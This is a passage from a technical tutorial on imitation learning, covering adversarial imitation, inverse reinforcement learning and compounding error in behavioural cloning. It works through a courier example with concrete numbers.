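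Later methods reduce the number of steps by reusing old rollouts. GAIL discards rollouts after each update because the policy that produced them has changed. Discriminator Actor Critic, a successor to GAIL, keeps them. Chang and colleagues object that its discriminator then compares the demonstrator with an even mixture of all the policies so far, so a successful match no longer guarantees that the latest policy behaves like the demonstrator. Their own method, AILBoost, also keeps the old policies and gives each one a weight. It draws one policy at the start of each trajectory and follows it to the end, so the discriminator compares the demonstrator with the same mixture of policies that is used to act. With as little as one demonstration, AILBoost performed competitively on a set of simulated control tasks.

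### A family of divergences

Jensen–Shannon is only one way to score a mismatch. An *f-divergence* is any measure of the form

Σ ρ_π × f( ρ_E / ρ_π )

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = −log u gives reverse KL, and f(u) = u log u gives forward KL. Ghasemipour and colleagues use this to arrange several imitation methods into a family. The training loop is the same for all of them, and the main difference is how they turn the discriminator's logit ℓ into a reward. The formulas in the last column follow Chirra and colleagues:

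| Method | Mismatch between occupancy measures | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL | Jensen–Shannon | log(1 + e^ℓ) |
| AIRL | reverse KL | ℓ |
| FAIRL | forward KL | −ℓ × e^ℓ |
| f-MAX | any f-divergence except forward KL | depends on f |

AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning) was also meant to recover the demonstrator's reward. AIRL's own reward is the easiest to interpret, because it is positive where the demonstrator goes more often than the learner, negative where he goes less often, and zero where both go equally often. GAIL's reward in the table, which is −log(1 − D) in another form, is close to zero where the learner goes far too often and rises where it goes too rarely, so it mainly encourages the learner to do more of what it does too rarely. The alternative, log D, mainly discourages the learner from doing what it does too often.

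f-MAX is Ghasemipour and colleagues' general recipe. It doesn't work for forward KL, so they designed FAIRL for that case. FAIRL's reward has an odd shape: it is highest where the demonstrator goes somewhat less often than the learner, and steeply negative where he goes much more often. The average reward over the learner's behaviour does equal minus the forward KL, but a policy update treats the reward as fixed, and then it can point the wrong way. For the learner that turns left half the time, FAIRL's reward is −0.47 for a left turn and 0.31 for a right turn, although the courier turns left more often than the learner does. Ghasemipour and colleagues interpret the effect as covering the demonstrator's behaviour from the outside inwards, and FAIRL did perform well in their simulated tasks. The courier's numbers suggest some caution about reading a method's behaviour off the divergence it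 is meant to minimise.

### Matching without an adversary

The alternation between discriminator and policy is awkward to train, and Chirra and colleagues still described adversarial methods as often considered unstable in 2025. Arenz and Neumann's remedy is to make the reward refer to the previous policy and to penalise the new policy for moving away from it. Reverse KL can be rewritten to show why this helps. If ρ_old is the occupancy measure of the previous policy, then

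KL(ρ_π ‖ ρ_E) = KL(ρ_π ‖ ρ_old) − Σ ρ_π × log( ρ_E / ρ_old )

The last term is the expected reward from a discriminator trained on the previous policy's rollouts. The equation holds for any new policy, however much it differs from the previous one, so the reward stays valid throughout the update. For the learner that turns left half the time, a single update that minimises the right-hand side produces a policy that turns left exactly 70% of the time. Arenz and Neumann optimise an upper bound with the same two components, and prove that even a large update improves the policy if the discriminator is optimal. They also show that AIRL is a special case of their method, although it was introduced as an adversarial one.

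Other methods need no new rollouts, and therefore no simulator. ValueDICE rewrites the reverse KL so that training needs only the demonstrations and the starting states. Chang and colleagues point out that its estimates are biased when the outcomes of actions are partly random. Arenz and Neumann point out that its optimization is still adversarial, with two opposing objectives. They derive a non-adversarial alternative, which outperformed both ValueDICE and cloning in their simulated robot tasks. Non-adversarial methods have a mixed record overall, however. According to Chirra and colleagues, adversarial methods often do as well or better, and adapt more easily to demonstrations that don't include actions.

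### Copying outcomes without seeing actions

A video of someone cooking shows where their hands go but not the signals that their muscles receive, so a clone has no actions to copy unless it first guesses them. Torabi and colleagues instead changed the discriminator's input. In their method, *generative adversarial imitation from observation* (GAIfO), the discriminator takes a state and the next state, (s, s′), and estimates whether the move came from the demonstrator. The rest of the loop is the same as in GAIL. The learner still chooses actions, but its reward depends only on their effects.

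Several policies can produce the same moves, because different actions may have the same effect. Torabi and colleagues accept this because they want the learner to have the same effect on the world as the demonstrator. Their discriminator takes moves as input because single states contain too little information. For example, someone who walks round a block clockwise spends as much time on each street as someone who walks anticlockwise.

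In simulated tasks with pendulums and walking figures, GAIfO performed about as well as GAIL, which was given the actions. The demonstrators were again policies trained by TRPO. When the recordings were camera images, GAIfO fell short of the demonstrator but matched a policy that TRPO had trained on images with the true reward, so the shortfall may come more from the difficulty of controlling a body from images than from the missing actions. Instead of using a demonstrator, Ghasemipour and colleagues drew a target distribution of positions by hand and trained a simulated arm to match it, so that the arm traced a wave on an imaginary cylinder.

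GAIfO would fail on the courier. His records contain only "first junction" and "second junction", and both turns at the first junction lead to the second. Every policy, including one that always turns right, therefore produces the same records. The method could work only if the records also showed which road he was on.

### What the courier's discriminator can see

GAIL's discriminator evaluates each of the demonstrator's turns separately. His memoryless counterpart has the same occupancy measure, so the best discriminator outputs ½ for all four state-action pairs. Every turn therefore earns the same reward, 0.69, and the policy gets no higher reward for reducing its 42% of mixed trips.

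Adding memory fixed this problem for the clone, but it doesn't here. A history-conditioned learner could match the courier's occupancy measure while mixing left and right turns on anywhere from 0 to 60% of its trips. In the worst case, it makes 40% of its trips LL, 30% LR and 30% RL, so it never fully serves the right side of town. The discriminator still outputs ½, because it never receives the two turns together, whereas the clone's log loss scores the second turn given the first.

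A mixture of policies like AILBoost's has the same problem. The right mixture of "always left" and "always right" would reproduce the courier exactly, but a discriminator that is given single state-action pairs would score it no higher than the memoryless policy. Chang and colleagues say that such mixtures can produce a larger set of occupancy measures than memoryless policies. By Syed and colleagues' theorem, this is true only if something, such as the size of the network, restricts the memoryless policies.

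Now suppose the discriminator is given whole trips. For the memoryless policy, its best output is 0.59 for an LL trip, 0.77 for an RR trip and zero for a mixed one, so it detects every mixed trip. A learner with memory can copy the courier's trips exactly, but a memoryless one has to compromise, and the compromise depends on the divergence. Reverse KL rules out mixed trips, so the best policy is again "always left", with a score of 0.36. "Always left" also has the lower Jensen–Shannon score here, at 0.12 against 0.18 for the policy with 42% mixed trips. Under forward KL, the policy with mixed trips is better. Ke and colleagues warn that Jensen–Shannon can lead to either compromise, depending on the task and on where training starts.

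Judging whole trajectories is harder in practice. Arenz and Neumann explain that each trajectory then gets a single reward, while standard reinforcement learning algorithms need one for each step. Without those algorithms, the search over policies is cruder, so adversarial methods usually match single steps. In the courier example, an easy solution is to show the discriminator the first turn whenever it judges the second, so that it can reward each step separately and still detect mixed trips. In real tasks, it is rarely so obvious which part of the past to include. The discriminator that Torabi and colleagues trained on images receives three consecutive frames, enough to show how fast a leg is moving but not a turn taken a minute earlier.

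## Recovering the reward behind the behaviour

GAIL's reward depends on the current policy and becomes the same for every action once the learner matches the demonstrator. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that explains what the demonstrator did and that a machine can still pursue after training.

The main argument for the method is that a reward is often much shorter than the behaviour it leads to. A driver's wish to arrive quickly and avoid sharp turns fits in a sentence, but the resulting policy must specify a turn at every junction on the way to every destination. Ghasemipour and colleagues trace the method to the intuition that a reward is the most concise and portable way to represent a task. A reward also covers situations missing from the recordings, because a planner can use it to choose actions there, whereas a clone can only extrapolate from the recorded actions.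 Inferring a reward also saves an engineer from writing one. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that writing a reward is hard even for a task as simple as inserting a peg using camera images.

### Every behaviour fits the zero reward

Stuart Russell defined the problem in 1998. As Osa and colleagues quote him, the learner gets measurements of an agent's behaviour and sensory inputs, along with a model of the physical environment, and must determine the reward the agent is optimising. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* described the set of all rewards that make a given policy optimal. This set is large, a problem they call *degeneracy*, and it always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, under which no behaviour is better than any other. Ng and Russell suggested choosing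 the reward that best separates the observed policy from the alternatives, which a linear program can find.

The courier shows why this isn't enough. If he always turned left, any reward at least as high for left as for right would explain his behaviour. But he turns right 30% of the time, and someone who always maximises his reward would do that only if both turns had equal reward. Equal rewards don't explain why he splits his turns 70/30. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar objection to methods that look for a reward separating the demonstrator's behaviour from the alternatives by a margin. Those methods do badly when no reward makes the behaviour both optimal and clearly better than everything else, which is common when people make mistakes.

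Another approach, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, keeps all the candidate rewards and gives each a probability. According to Gleave and Toyer, researchers had shown it working only in relatively simple environments by 2022.

### Choosing better trips more often

Ziebart and colleagues instead assume that people choose better trajectories more often. If R(τ) is the return of a trajectory, its probability is

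P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories. Trajectories with equal returns are equally likely, and each extra unit of return multiplies the probability by about 2.7. Someone who chooses in this way is *Boltzmann-rational*: he makes mistakes, but expensive ones less often than cheap ones. The zero reward no longer explains everything, because it predicts that the courier makes each of the four possible trips 25% of the time.

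The formula can also be justified without psychology. Suppose we want a distribution over trips whose average features, such as the average number of left turns, match the demonstrator's. Many distributions do, and the *principle of maximum entropy* is to choose the most random of them, because any other would add a preference that the averages don't support. For deterministic dynamics, this gives the formula above, with R a weighted sum of the features.

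The formula applies to whole trips, whereas some earlier methods applied the exponential to single actions, scoring each by the return it would bring if the person acted perfectly afterwards. Ziebart and colleagues show why this matters with three equally good routes, two of which begin on the same road. The action-based model gives the separate route a probability of one half and the other two a quarter each, while the trip-based model gives each route a third. For the courier, the two models agree because both turns at the first junction leave him with the same options.

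### One round of learning

Suppose that the reward is w for a left turn and zero for a right turn. The learner looks for the w that makes the recorded trips most probable. The average log-probability of a recorded trip is w times the courier's average number of left turns, minus log Z. Its gradient, the direction in which to change the weight, is

gradient = demonstrator's average feature total − model's average feature total

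If the courier turns left more often than the model predicts, w goes up. With several features, each weight changes in the same way.

To find the model's average, the program needs the policy that goes with the current weights. Gleave and Toyer compute it by *soft value iteration*, which works backwards from the end of the trip:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + the average of V(s′) over the possible next states

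V(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a))

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Q is the value of an action and V is the value of a state. V is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of Q, so it depends on the Q of every action, whereas ordinary planning would set V to the largest Q.

Start with w = 0. The model then turns left half the time and makes one left turn a trip on average, while the courier makes 1.4. The gradient is 0.4, so with a step size of 1 the new weight is 0.4. The next round goes as follows:

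1. At the second junction, Q is 0.4 for left and 0 for right, so V is log(e^0.4 + 1), or 0.91.
2. At the first junction, Q is 0.4 + 0.91 = 1.31 for left and 0.91 for right.
3. The policy turns left with probability 0.60 at both junctions, or 1.20 times a trip.
4. The gradient is 1.4 − 1.20 = 0.20, so w rises to 0.60.

The weight settles at ln(7/3), about 0.85. There the model turns left 70% of the time and the gradient is zero.

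Like behavioural cloning, this procedure makes the recorded trips as probable as possible, which minimises the same log loss. But its parameters determine a reward, which a planner then turns into action probabilities, whereas a clone's parameters determine those probabilities directly.

### When outcomes depend on luck

The trip formula goes wrong when the same action can have different outcomes. For this case, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied exp(R) by the probabilities of the moves, an approximation that assumes chance has little effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer give an example, adapted from Ziebart's thesis, in which it fails. A driver can take a long, safe road to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a loss of 100. Without discounting, the approximation gives the safe trip a weight of e, the successful shortcut e/2 and the failed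 one almost nothing. It therefore predicts that a third of all trips are successful shortcuts and that shortcuts almost never fail, as if the driver could choose the outcome.

*Maximum causal entropy* inference, which Ziebart and others developed later, corrects this. It counts only the randomness in the person's choices, given what he knew when he made them:

H(π) = the average over trajectories of Σ log( 1 / π(a_t | s_t) )

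Soft value iteration already follows this rule, because it averages over the possible next states before it compares actions. The shortcut is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−100) = −49.5, compared with 1 for the safe road, so the model almost never takes it. If we used the faulty formula to infer a reward from the records of a careful driver, we could mistake his caution for a dislike of the shortcut itself.

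### Learning what taxi drivers prefer

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose trips they tracked by GPS for twelve weeks. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, but the reward had only 22 features, for characteristics such as road type, speed, number of lanes and sharpness of turns. After removing trips that were too short, circular or noisy, they trained the model on a fifth of the rest (about 1,850 trips) and tested it on the other 7,403.

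The model's most likely route between the start and end of a trip matched 78.8% of the distance the driver covered. The fastest route matched 72.4%, and the best of the other inference methods matched 77.7%. The model matched at least 90% of the distance on 53% of trips, compared with 43% for the fastest route.

The advantage over other inference methods is small, and the comparison did not include a clone. But the experiment illustrates how one short reward can apply to many planning problems, since each destination creates a different problem and the researchers used the same weights for all of them. A clone would need some other way to apply what it learned about one destination to the next.

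### An imitator or an optimiser

The courier's inferred reward is 0.85 higher for a left turn than for a right one. What a machine does with this number depends on how hard it pursues the reward. Let β be a number that multiplies every reward before soft value iteration computes the policy. At β = 1, the policy samples actions at the same "temperature" that the inference assumed. Higher values make it pursue the reward harder:

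| β | Left turns | Mixed trips | Trips that fully serve the right side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 70% | 42% | 9% |
| 2 | 84% | 26% | 2% |
| 5 | 99% | 3% | 0.02% |
| no limit | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With the same inferred reward, the machine imitates the courier's individual turns when β = 1, but becomes an optimiser that always turns left as β grows without limit.

Whether the optimiser is an improvement depends on why the courier turns right. The Boltzmann model treats right turns as choices of a worse option. If they are mistakes, the optimiser outperforms him, earning 1.69 a trip under the inferred reward against his 1.19. This is an advantage over cloning, which aims only to reproduce the demonstrator. But if he turns right because he has customers there, the optimiser stops serving them. The 70/30 split alone can't show which explanation is correct.

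Only the product of the reward and β affects the predicted choices, so 0.85 is not an absolute measure of how much he prefers left. A reward twice as large with half the β would fit the same data equally well. An optimiser needs only the sign of the reward difference, but an imitator also needs the right scale.

The result also depends on what the state includes. If the state at the second junction records the first turn, the inferred reward can reflect that he always repeats it. The reward for repeating a turn then grows without limit, because any finite reward would still predict a few mixed trips. In practice an engineer would stop the training or penalise large rewards. In the limit, the total reward for an all-left trip is 0.85 higher than for an all-right trip, half the 1.69 difference in the memoryless version. Sampling at β = 1 now reproduces his actual trips, 70% all-left and 30%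 all-right, while the optimiser still always turns left.

### What inference adds in the same environment

Ho and Ermon worked out what happens when someone infers a reward and then runs reinforcement learning on it in the same environment. They use a cost c, which is just the reward with its sign reversed, and define the two stages as follows:

IRL: choose the cost c that maximises −ψ(c) + min over π of ( −H(π) + E_π[c] ) − E_E[c]

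RL: choose the policy π that minimises −H(π) + E_π[c]

Here E_π[c] and E_E[c] are the expected total costs of the learner and the demonstrator, and H is the causal entropy. The goal is to find a cost that is low for the demonstrator and high for other policies. ψ is a *regulariser*, a penalty that an engineer can use to discourage some cost functions.

Ho and Ermon's Proposition 3.2 combines the two stages into one. The final policy is the one that minimises

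−H(π) + ψ*( ρ_π − ρ_E )

where ψ*(x), the *convex conjugate* of ψ, is the largest value of x · c − ψ(c) over all costs c. In words, the two stages together find a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the demonstrator's, with some preference for randomness, and the regulariser determines what counts as close.

If ψ is constant, no cost function is penalised more than another. Suppose the learner then turns left at the first junction slightly too often. Raising the cost of that turn without limit makes ψ* infinite, and lowering it without limit does the same if the learner turns left too rarely. The two occupancy measures must therefore be identical:

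ρ_π = ρ_E

This is Corollary 3.2.1. Like prices in a market, the costs rise for whatever the learner does too often and fall for whatever it does too rarely, until its behaviour matches the human's. Inferring the cost is the mathematical *dual* of matching occupancy measures. The courier's weight rose in the same way until the model made 1.4 left turns a trip.

For the courier, then, unregularised inference followed by reinforcement learning just produces his memoryless counterpart, with its 42% of mixed trips. There is also a direct way to see why an unrestricted reward may add nothing. Take any memoryless demonstrator who gives every action some probability, and let the reward be

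r(s, a) = log π_E(a | s)

Soft value iteration then gives every state a value of zero and returns π_E itself. For the courier's turns, the rewards are log 0.7 = −0.36 for left and log 0.3 = −1.20 for right, which again differ by 0.85. This reward only restates the policy, and a clone would have learned the same probabilities without a planner.

So any advantage of recovering a reward over matching must come from elsewhere. It may come from using the reward in a changed environment, or from pursuing it harder than the demonstrator did, as the optimiser does. It may also come from restricting which rewards the inference can choose, as Ziebart and colleagues did with their 22 features. The restriction lets a learner apply what it learned on one road to other roads of the same kind, but it carries the same risk as a poor choice of features in feature matching. If the reward can only assign a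 fixed value to each left turn, the inference will predict a 70% chance of turning left at both junctions, even for someone who turns left 90% of the time at the first and 50% at the second.

### Reading a reward from a discriminator

In large environments, the step of inference that takes the most computation is finding a new policy after every change to the reward. *Guided cost learning* avoids solving this problem in full each time. As Gleave and Toyer describe it, the program samples trajectories from a policy that is only roughly right and gives more weight to those the policy produces too rarely. A few steps of reinforcement learning then bring the policy closer to the current reward. Later work adapted this procedure to train the policy against a discriminator, but the discriminator scored whole trajectories, which made its estimates too noisy to train well.

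Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, moved the contest to single steps. Their method, AIRL, follows the same training loop as GAIL, but its discriminator has a fixed form:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / ( exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s) )

The program already knows π(a | s), the learner's own probability for the action, and inserts it into the formula. Only f is learned (it has nothing to do with the features above). The policy's reward is the discriminator's logit:

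log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a) − log π(a | s)

Over a trajectory, the first term sums to the return under f and the second to a bonus for randomness. Training the policy is therefore the same kind of reinforcement learning that the causal entropy model attributes to the demonstrator, with f as the reward.

The fixed form of AIRL's discriminator matters because, as Fu and colleagues point out, GAIL's discriminator ends up outputting ½ for every input, so no reward can be recovered from it. AIRL's discriminator also ends up at ½, but this happens when exp(f) equals the learner's policy, π(a | s). By then the learner's policy equals the demonstrator's, π_E(a | s), so f = log π_E(a | s).

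The courier's numbers make the difference clearer. For a perfect discriminator of this form,

f(s, a) = log π_E(a | s) + log( ρ_E(s) / ρ_π(s) )

The last term is zero for him, because every learner visits both junctions once a trip. When the learner turns left half the time, D is 0.58 for left and 0.38 for right, as it was for GAIL. But f is −0.36 for left and −1.20 for right, and these values stay the same as the learner changes. In environments where the learner and the demonstrator visit different states, f keeps changing until they visit the same states equally often.

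However, f is once again just the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy. Fu and colleagues identify it with the *advantage*, Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how good an action is compared with the value of the state. The advantage depends on what happens later, and therefore on the dynamics of the training environment. To separate the two, they split f into parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γ × h(s′) − h(s)

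where γ is the discount factor that gives later steps less weight. The idea is that g should learn the reward itself, while h learns the value of each state. If the true reward depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic and the environment meets a further technical condition, they prove that g equals the true reward plus a constant. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same construction and states the same result.

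Fu and colleagues found that AIRL performed about as well as GAIL on ordinary imitation tasks, as one would expect from the duality. AIRL did better when they reused its reward in altered environments. The courier doesn't meet the conditions for recovering a reward this way. As with GAIfO, his records would have to include which road he took for this version of AIRL to recover any preference between left and right.

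## Do small copying errors grow over a long task?

Adversarial imitation and inverse reinforcement learning take far more computation than cloning, and usually a simulator as well. The oldest argument for going to this trouble is that a clone's small mistakes lead to larger ones. A cloned driver that drifts a little to the left reaches a position missing from the recordings, steers less well there and drifts further. Researchers call this *compounding error*. (A clone can also fail on a long task because it relies on a misleading cue, which is a different problem.)

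### The quadratic bound

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell turned the argument into a theorem in 2010. Take a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same state. Let ε be the average probability, per step, that the clone would do something else in the states he visits. If each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, the theorem, as Foster and colleagues restate it, says that the clone's expected return falls short of the demonstrator's by at most about

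T × ε × T

The first T is the number of steps on which the clone can make an error. The second is the most reward it can lose from one error, because it may receive none for the rest of the trajectory.

Suppose a van has a 0.1% chance of leaving the road at each step. If it can never get back, the probability that it is off the road at step t is 1 − 0.999^t, and adding these probabilities over all steps gives the expected number of steps off the road. If it gets back at once, each slip keeps it off the road for only one step.

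| Horizon | Steps off course, no recovery | Steps off course, immediate recovery | Bound, εT² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 200 | 18.8 | 0.2 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 1 | 1,000 |

If the van can't recover from a slip, doubling the trip from 100 to 200 steps nearly quadruples the time it spends off course. On shorter trips, the bound is about twice the actual time off course, because the average slip comes halfway through the trip. Growth slows on very long trips only because the van can't be off the road for more steps than the trip has.

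The calculation assumes that the van can't recover and that its error rate stays at 0.1% however long the task is. Researchers have challenged both assumptions.

### Asking the demonstrator about the learner's states

DAgger, a method from 2011, teaches the learner to recover by asking the demonstrator for help:

1. Train a clone on the recordings.
2. Let the clone act, and record the states it reaches.
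3. Ask the demonstrator what he would do in each of those states.
4. Add his answers to the recordings, train again and repeat.

When a clone drifts onto the verge, DAgger gets the correct action for that situation from the demonstrator. Ordinary recordings would leave that action out. Like GAIL, DAgger needs rollouts, but GAIL gets its corrections from a discriminator.

These corrections help only if the task allows recovery. The *recoverability* parameter, μ, is the largest drop in expected return that a single wrong action can cause if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. DAgger's bound replaces one T in the clone's T²ε with μ, giving μTε. On a wide, empty road, a bad turn loses about one step's reward, so μ is about 1 and the shortfall grows linearly with the horizon. Beside a cliff, a bad turn can lose the reward for the rest of the trip, so μ is close to T and DAgger's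 guarantee is no better than the clone's.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) point out in *How to Guide Your Learner* that DAgger also requires the demonstrator to label actions while the learner is in control. This can be unsafe, and the labels are likely to be worse because the demonstrator doesn't feel the effects of the actions he recommends. In their method, AdapMen, the demonstrator takes over whenever the learner's action would lose more than a set amount of reward. Raising this threshold makes interventions rarer but lets through more small mistakes. A threshold of zero puts the demonstrator in control throughout, which is the same as cloning. Liu and colleagues prove that the shortfall grows almost linearly with the horizon if large mistakes are rare enough. Unlike DAgger's guarantee, theirs doesn't require the task to be recoverable.

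### Does the error rate stay fixed?

In 2024, Foster and colleagues challenged the assumption about the error rate. The usual proof combines two worst cases that can't happen together. If the learner chooses among |Π| candidate policies using n recorded trajectories, its error rate per step is at most about log|Π| / n. This bound doesn't shrink as trajectories get longer, because the recordings may have missed some kind of trajectory entirely, and the learner may get every step of it wrong. But the errors are then concentrated in a few trajectories and leave the rest unaffected.

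Errors do the most damage when they are spread out, with one early error in each of many trajectories. But a policy that made such errors would conflict with the training data. If it differed from the demonstrator somewhere in a tenth of his trajectories, the chance that 100 recordings would contain no such difference is about 0.003%.

Foster and colleagues therefore count trajectories that contain at least one error, instead of counting errors. With probability 1 − δ, a clone trained with log loss falls short of a deterministic demonstrator by at most

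8 × R × log(2|Π| / δ) / n

where R is the largest possible total reward. With a million candidate policies and 10,000 recordings, the clone loses at most 1.4% of R, with 95% confidence, whether the task has a hundred steps or a hundred thousand. If the only reward is one point for delivering a parcel, R is 1 and the horizon disappears from the bound. If every step can earn a point, R equals T and the bound grows linearly. DAgger's guarantee is also linear at best, and it requires a demonstrator who answers questions.

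Log loss suits this argument because the dynamics cancel, so minimising it makes the complete recorded trajectories as probable as possible. Foster and colleagues show that counting wrong actions would also work if training found a policy with no errors on the recordings. If training stops slightly short of that, the extra factor of T can return, whereas stopping slightly short of the minimum log loss makes the result only slightly worse.

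### What the guarantee assumes

The number of candidate policies must not grow with the horizon, and it doesn't if the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as a language model does for every token. If each step had its own policy, log|Π| would be T times as large, and the bound would again be quadratic for tasks where the policy can earn a point at every step. DAgger does have an advantage in that case, but Foster and colleagues say that practically all empirical work shares parameters across steps.

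One of the candidate policies must also match the demonstrator. If even the best one makes an error on 0.1% of the demonstrator's steps, the quadratic bound can apply again, no matter how many recordings there are.

The courier's memoryless clone doesn't meet this condition. If the courier passed ten junctions instead of two and still made the same turn at all of them, the clone would make the same turn at all ten on only 2.8% of trips. DAgger wouldn't change this, because a memoryless learner gets the same input at a junction whether the courier would answer "left" or "right" on that trip.

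The result also weakens for demonstrators who act at random. Suppose the courier earns a coin for each left turn on a route with T junctions, and he repeats his first turn at every later junction. A clone with memory has to estimate the 70% probability behind that first turn from n recorded trips, with a typical error of √(0.21/n). With 100 trips, that is 4.6 percentage points, or 4.6 coins on a route of 100 junctions. Keeping the typical error to one coin takes 0.21 × T² recordings, or 2,100 for 100 junctions and 8,400 for 200.

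Foster and colleagues prove that some quadratic growth of this kind is unavoidable for random demonstrators, even for methods that can ask the demonstrator questions. The growth depends on how much the demonstrator's random choices affect the reward. If the courier instead earned one point for serving a side of town completely, an all-left trip and an all-right trip would earn the same, and a wrong estimate of the 70% would not reduce the reward. If no single choice can change the return by much, the number of recordings needed grows only linearly.

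Asking the demonstrator questions can still help in some tasks. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the demonstrator chooses the first action by a very complicated random rule, but the right second action makes up for any first one. An offline learner needs many recordings because it has to copy the complicated rule, while DAgger only has to learn the correcting second action.

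### Tests with longer tasks

To test the theory, Foster and colleagues trained clones on tasks of 50 to 500 steps, scaling the rewards so that the demonstrator's average return stayed the same at every length. The clone's shortfall hardly depended on task length in Walker2d, where a simulated figure learns to walk. It fell slightly as tasks grew longer in BeamRider, an Atari game, perhaps because longer trajectories contain more examples.

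In two other tasks, the shortfall did grow with the length of the task. It grew when a small language model had to complete strings of brackets so that each bracket closed in the right order, and it grew slightly in a simple driving game. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the demonstrators, which had to be more complicated for longer tasks. As evidence, they report that a rough measure of complexity, based on the size of the network's weights, rose sharply for the brackets and only a little for the driving game.

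These experiments support the theory where its assumptions hold. However, the demonstrators were neural networks and each clone had the same architecture as its demonstrator, so the clone was guaranteed to be able to represent the demonstrator's policy. Nobody can guarantee this when the demonstrator is a person.

### When actions are continuous

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, object that the guarantee isn't useful for a robot copying a deterministic demonstrator, because it requires the clone to choose exactly the demonstrator's action most of the time. This is possible when the choice is between two turns or from a vocabulary of tokens, but if a driver steers by 3.00 degrees and the clone by 3.01, that counts as an error. With more samples of a smooth steering curve, the average size of the error can shrink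 towards zero while the probability of an exact match stays at zero. Rounding the angles into bins would make exact matches possible, but the resulting rounding error can also grow.

What matters for a robot is therefore how the size of an error changes over time. A simplified version of their construction, reduced to one dimension, shows how it can grow. Let x be a van's distance from its line and u the steering command. Without steering, the distance halves at every step. Somebody has wired the steering in one of two ways:

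wiring A: next x = 0.5x + u

wiring B: next x = 0.5x − u

A demonstrator with wiring A steers u = −0.6x, and one with wiring B steers u = 0.6x. In both cases the next x is −0.1x, so any deviation shrinks to a tenth of its size in one step. But if the van has wiring B and the learner steers as for wiring A, the next x is 1.1x. A deviation of one millimetre then grows to 12 centimetres after 50 steps and 14 metres after 100. If the demonstrators never left the line, the recordings wouldn't show how either of them corrects a deviation, and the learner would have to guess.

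In this example the learner could avoid the problem by not steering at all. In the full construction, which has more dimensions, doing nothing would fail to copy what the recordings do show. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that any policy of a simple type will then do badly in one of the possible systems. By "simple" they mean smooth, memoryless and with the same random noise in every state, like the Gaussian policies that minimise squared error. Let e be the error that a learner can achieve on the demonstrator's own states. Its error when it acts is then at least proportional to

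1.05^T × e

up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. The factor is 132 at 100 steps and about 17,000 at 200. This can happen even in very forgiving systems, where the effects of a disturbance fade exponentially both without steering and with the demonstrator in control.

The result applies to any method that learns only from the recordings, including cloning, inverse reinforcement learning without new rollouts, and reinforcement learning from recorded data, even if the learner is given the reward. It doesn't cover methods that act in the environment during training, such as GAIL, because running the policy in the van would soon reveal that its deviations were growing.

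This result is about the worst case, so it doesn't mean that robots trained by cloning will usually fail. In Walker2d, which also has continuous actions, the clone's shortfall hardly changed between 50 and 500 steps.

### Chunks of actions and deliberate disturbance

The exponential growth requires a simple policy, so a more complicated one might avoid it. Simchowitz and colleagues tested this on a simulated version of their hard system. Cloning with squared error performed badly, a diffusion policy did better, and executing its actions in blocks of four or eight improved it further. Their demonstrator was deterministic, so the diffusion policy's advantage didn't come from reproducing varied behaviour. This agrees with the benchmark by Pan and colleagues, in which variety mattered less than the usual explanation of diffusion policies implies. However, wrong corrections did so much harm in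 this system that sending no commands at all worked better over time than any of the learned policies.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves more general guarantees for two techniques that robot engineers already use. In *action chunking*, the policy observes the state once, predicts a sequence of actions and carries them all out before observing the state again.

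Looking less often can help keep the deviation small. In one example, the van has wiring B but the learner plans for wiring A. If the learner looks at every step, it keeps reacting to its own mistakes, and after four steps the deviation is 1.46 times its original size. If it plans four actions at once, it makes the last three small, because under wiring A the first would remove most of the deviation. The deviation grows to 1.1 times its original size after the first action, but then shrinks by itself to 0.49, 0.25 and 0.12 times that original size.

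Chunking works here because the van returns to its line without steering. Zhang and colleagues prove that long enough chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially in any system with this kind of stability. They argue that many robot arms have it, because the policy only sets where the arm should move, and a fast low-level controller keeps it on course. A drone or a walking robot that would fall without constant corrections lacks this stability.

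Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, for systems that are unstable without control, no choice of policy or training method is enough to stop small copying errors from growing if the learner has only ordinary recordings. Plain cloning works if the recordings are spread widely enough around the demonstrator's usual path.

Zhang and colleagues achieve this by adding random noise to some of the demonstrator's actions as he carries them out. The noise pushes him slightly off course, so the recordings include his corrections. Pomerleau's shifted images served the same purpose, but here the demonstrator supplies the corrections himself. The guarantee assumes he can recover from small disturbances. Unlike DAgger, the method doesn't require him to say what he would do in states the learner reaches.

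In simulation, strong enough noise made cloning about as good as more elaborate methods on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running task. On Humanoid, methods that repeatedly went back to the demonstrator, including DAgger, sometimes did worse than cloning with noise, partly because a poor learner visited states that were not useful to learn from. With a human demonstrator, someone has to decide how much noise is safe to add to the controls.

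### Why adversarial methods needed fewer demonstrations

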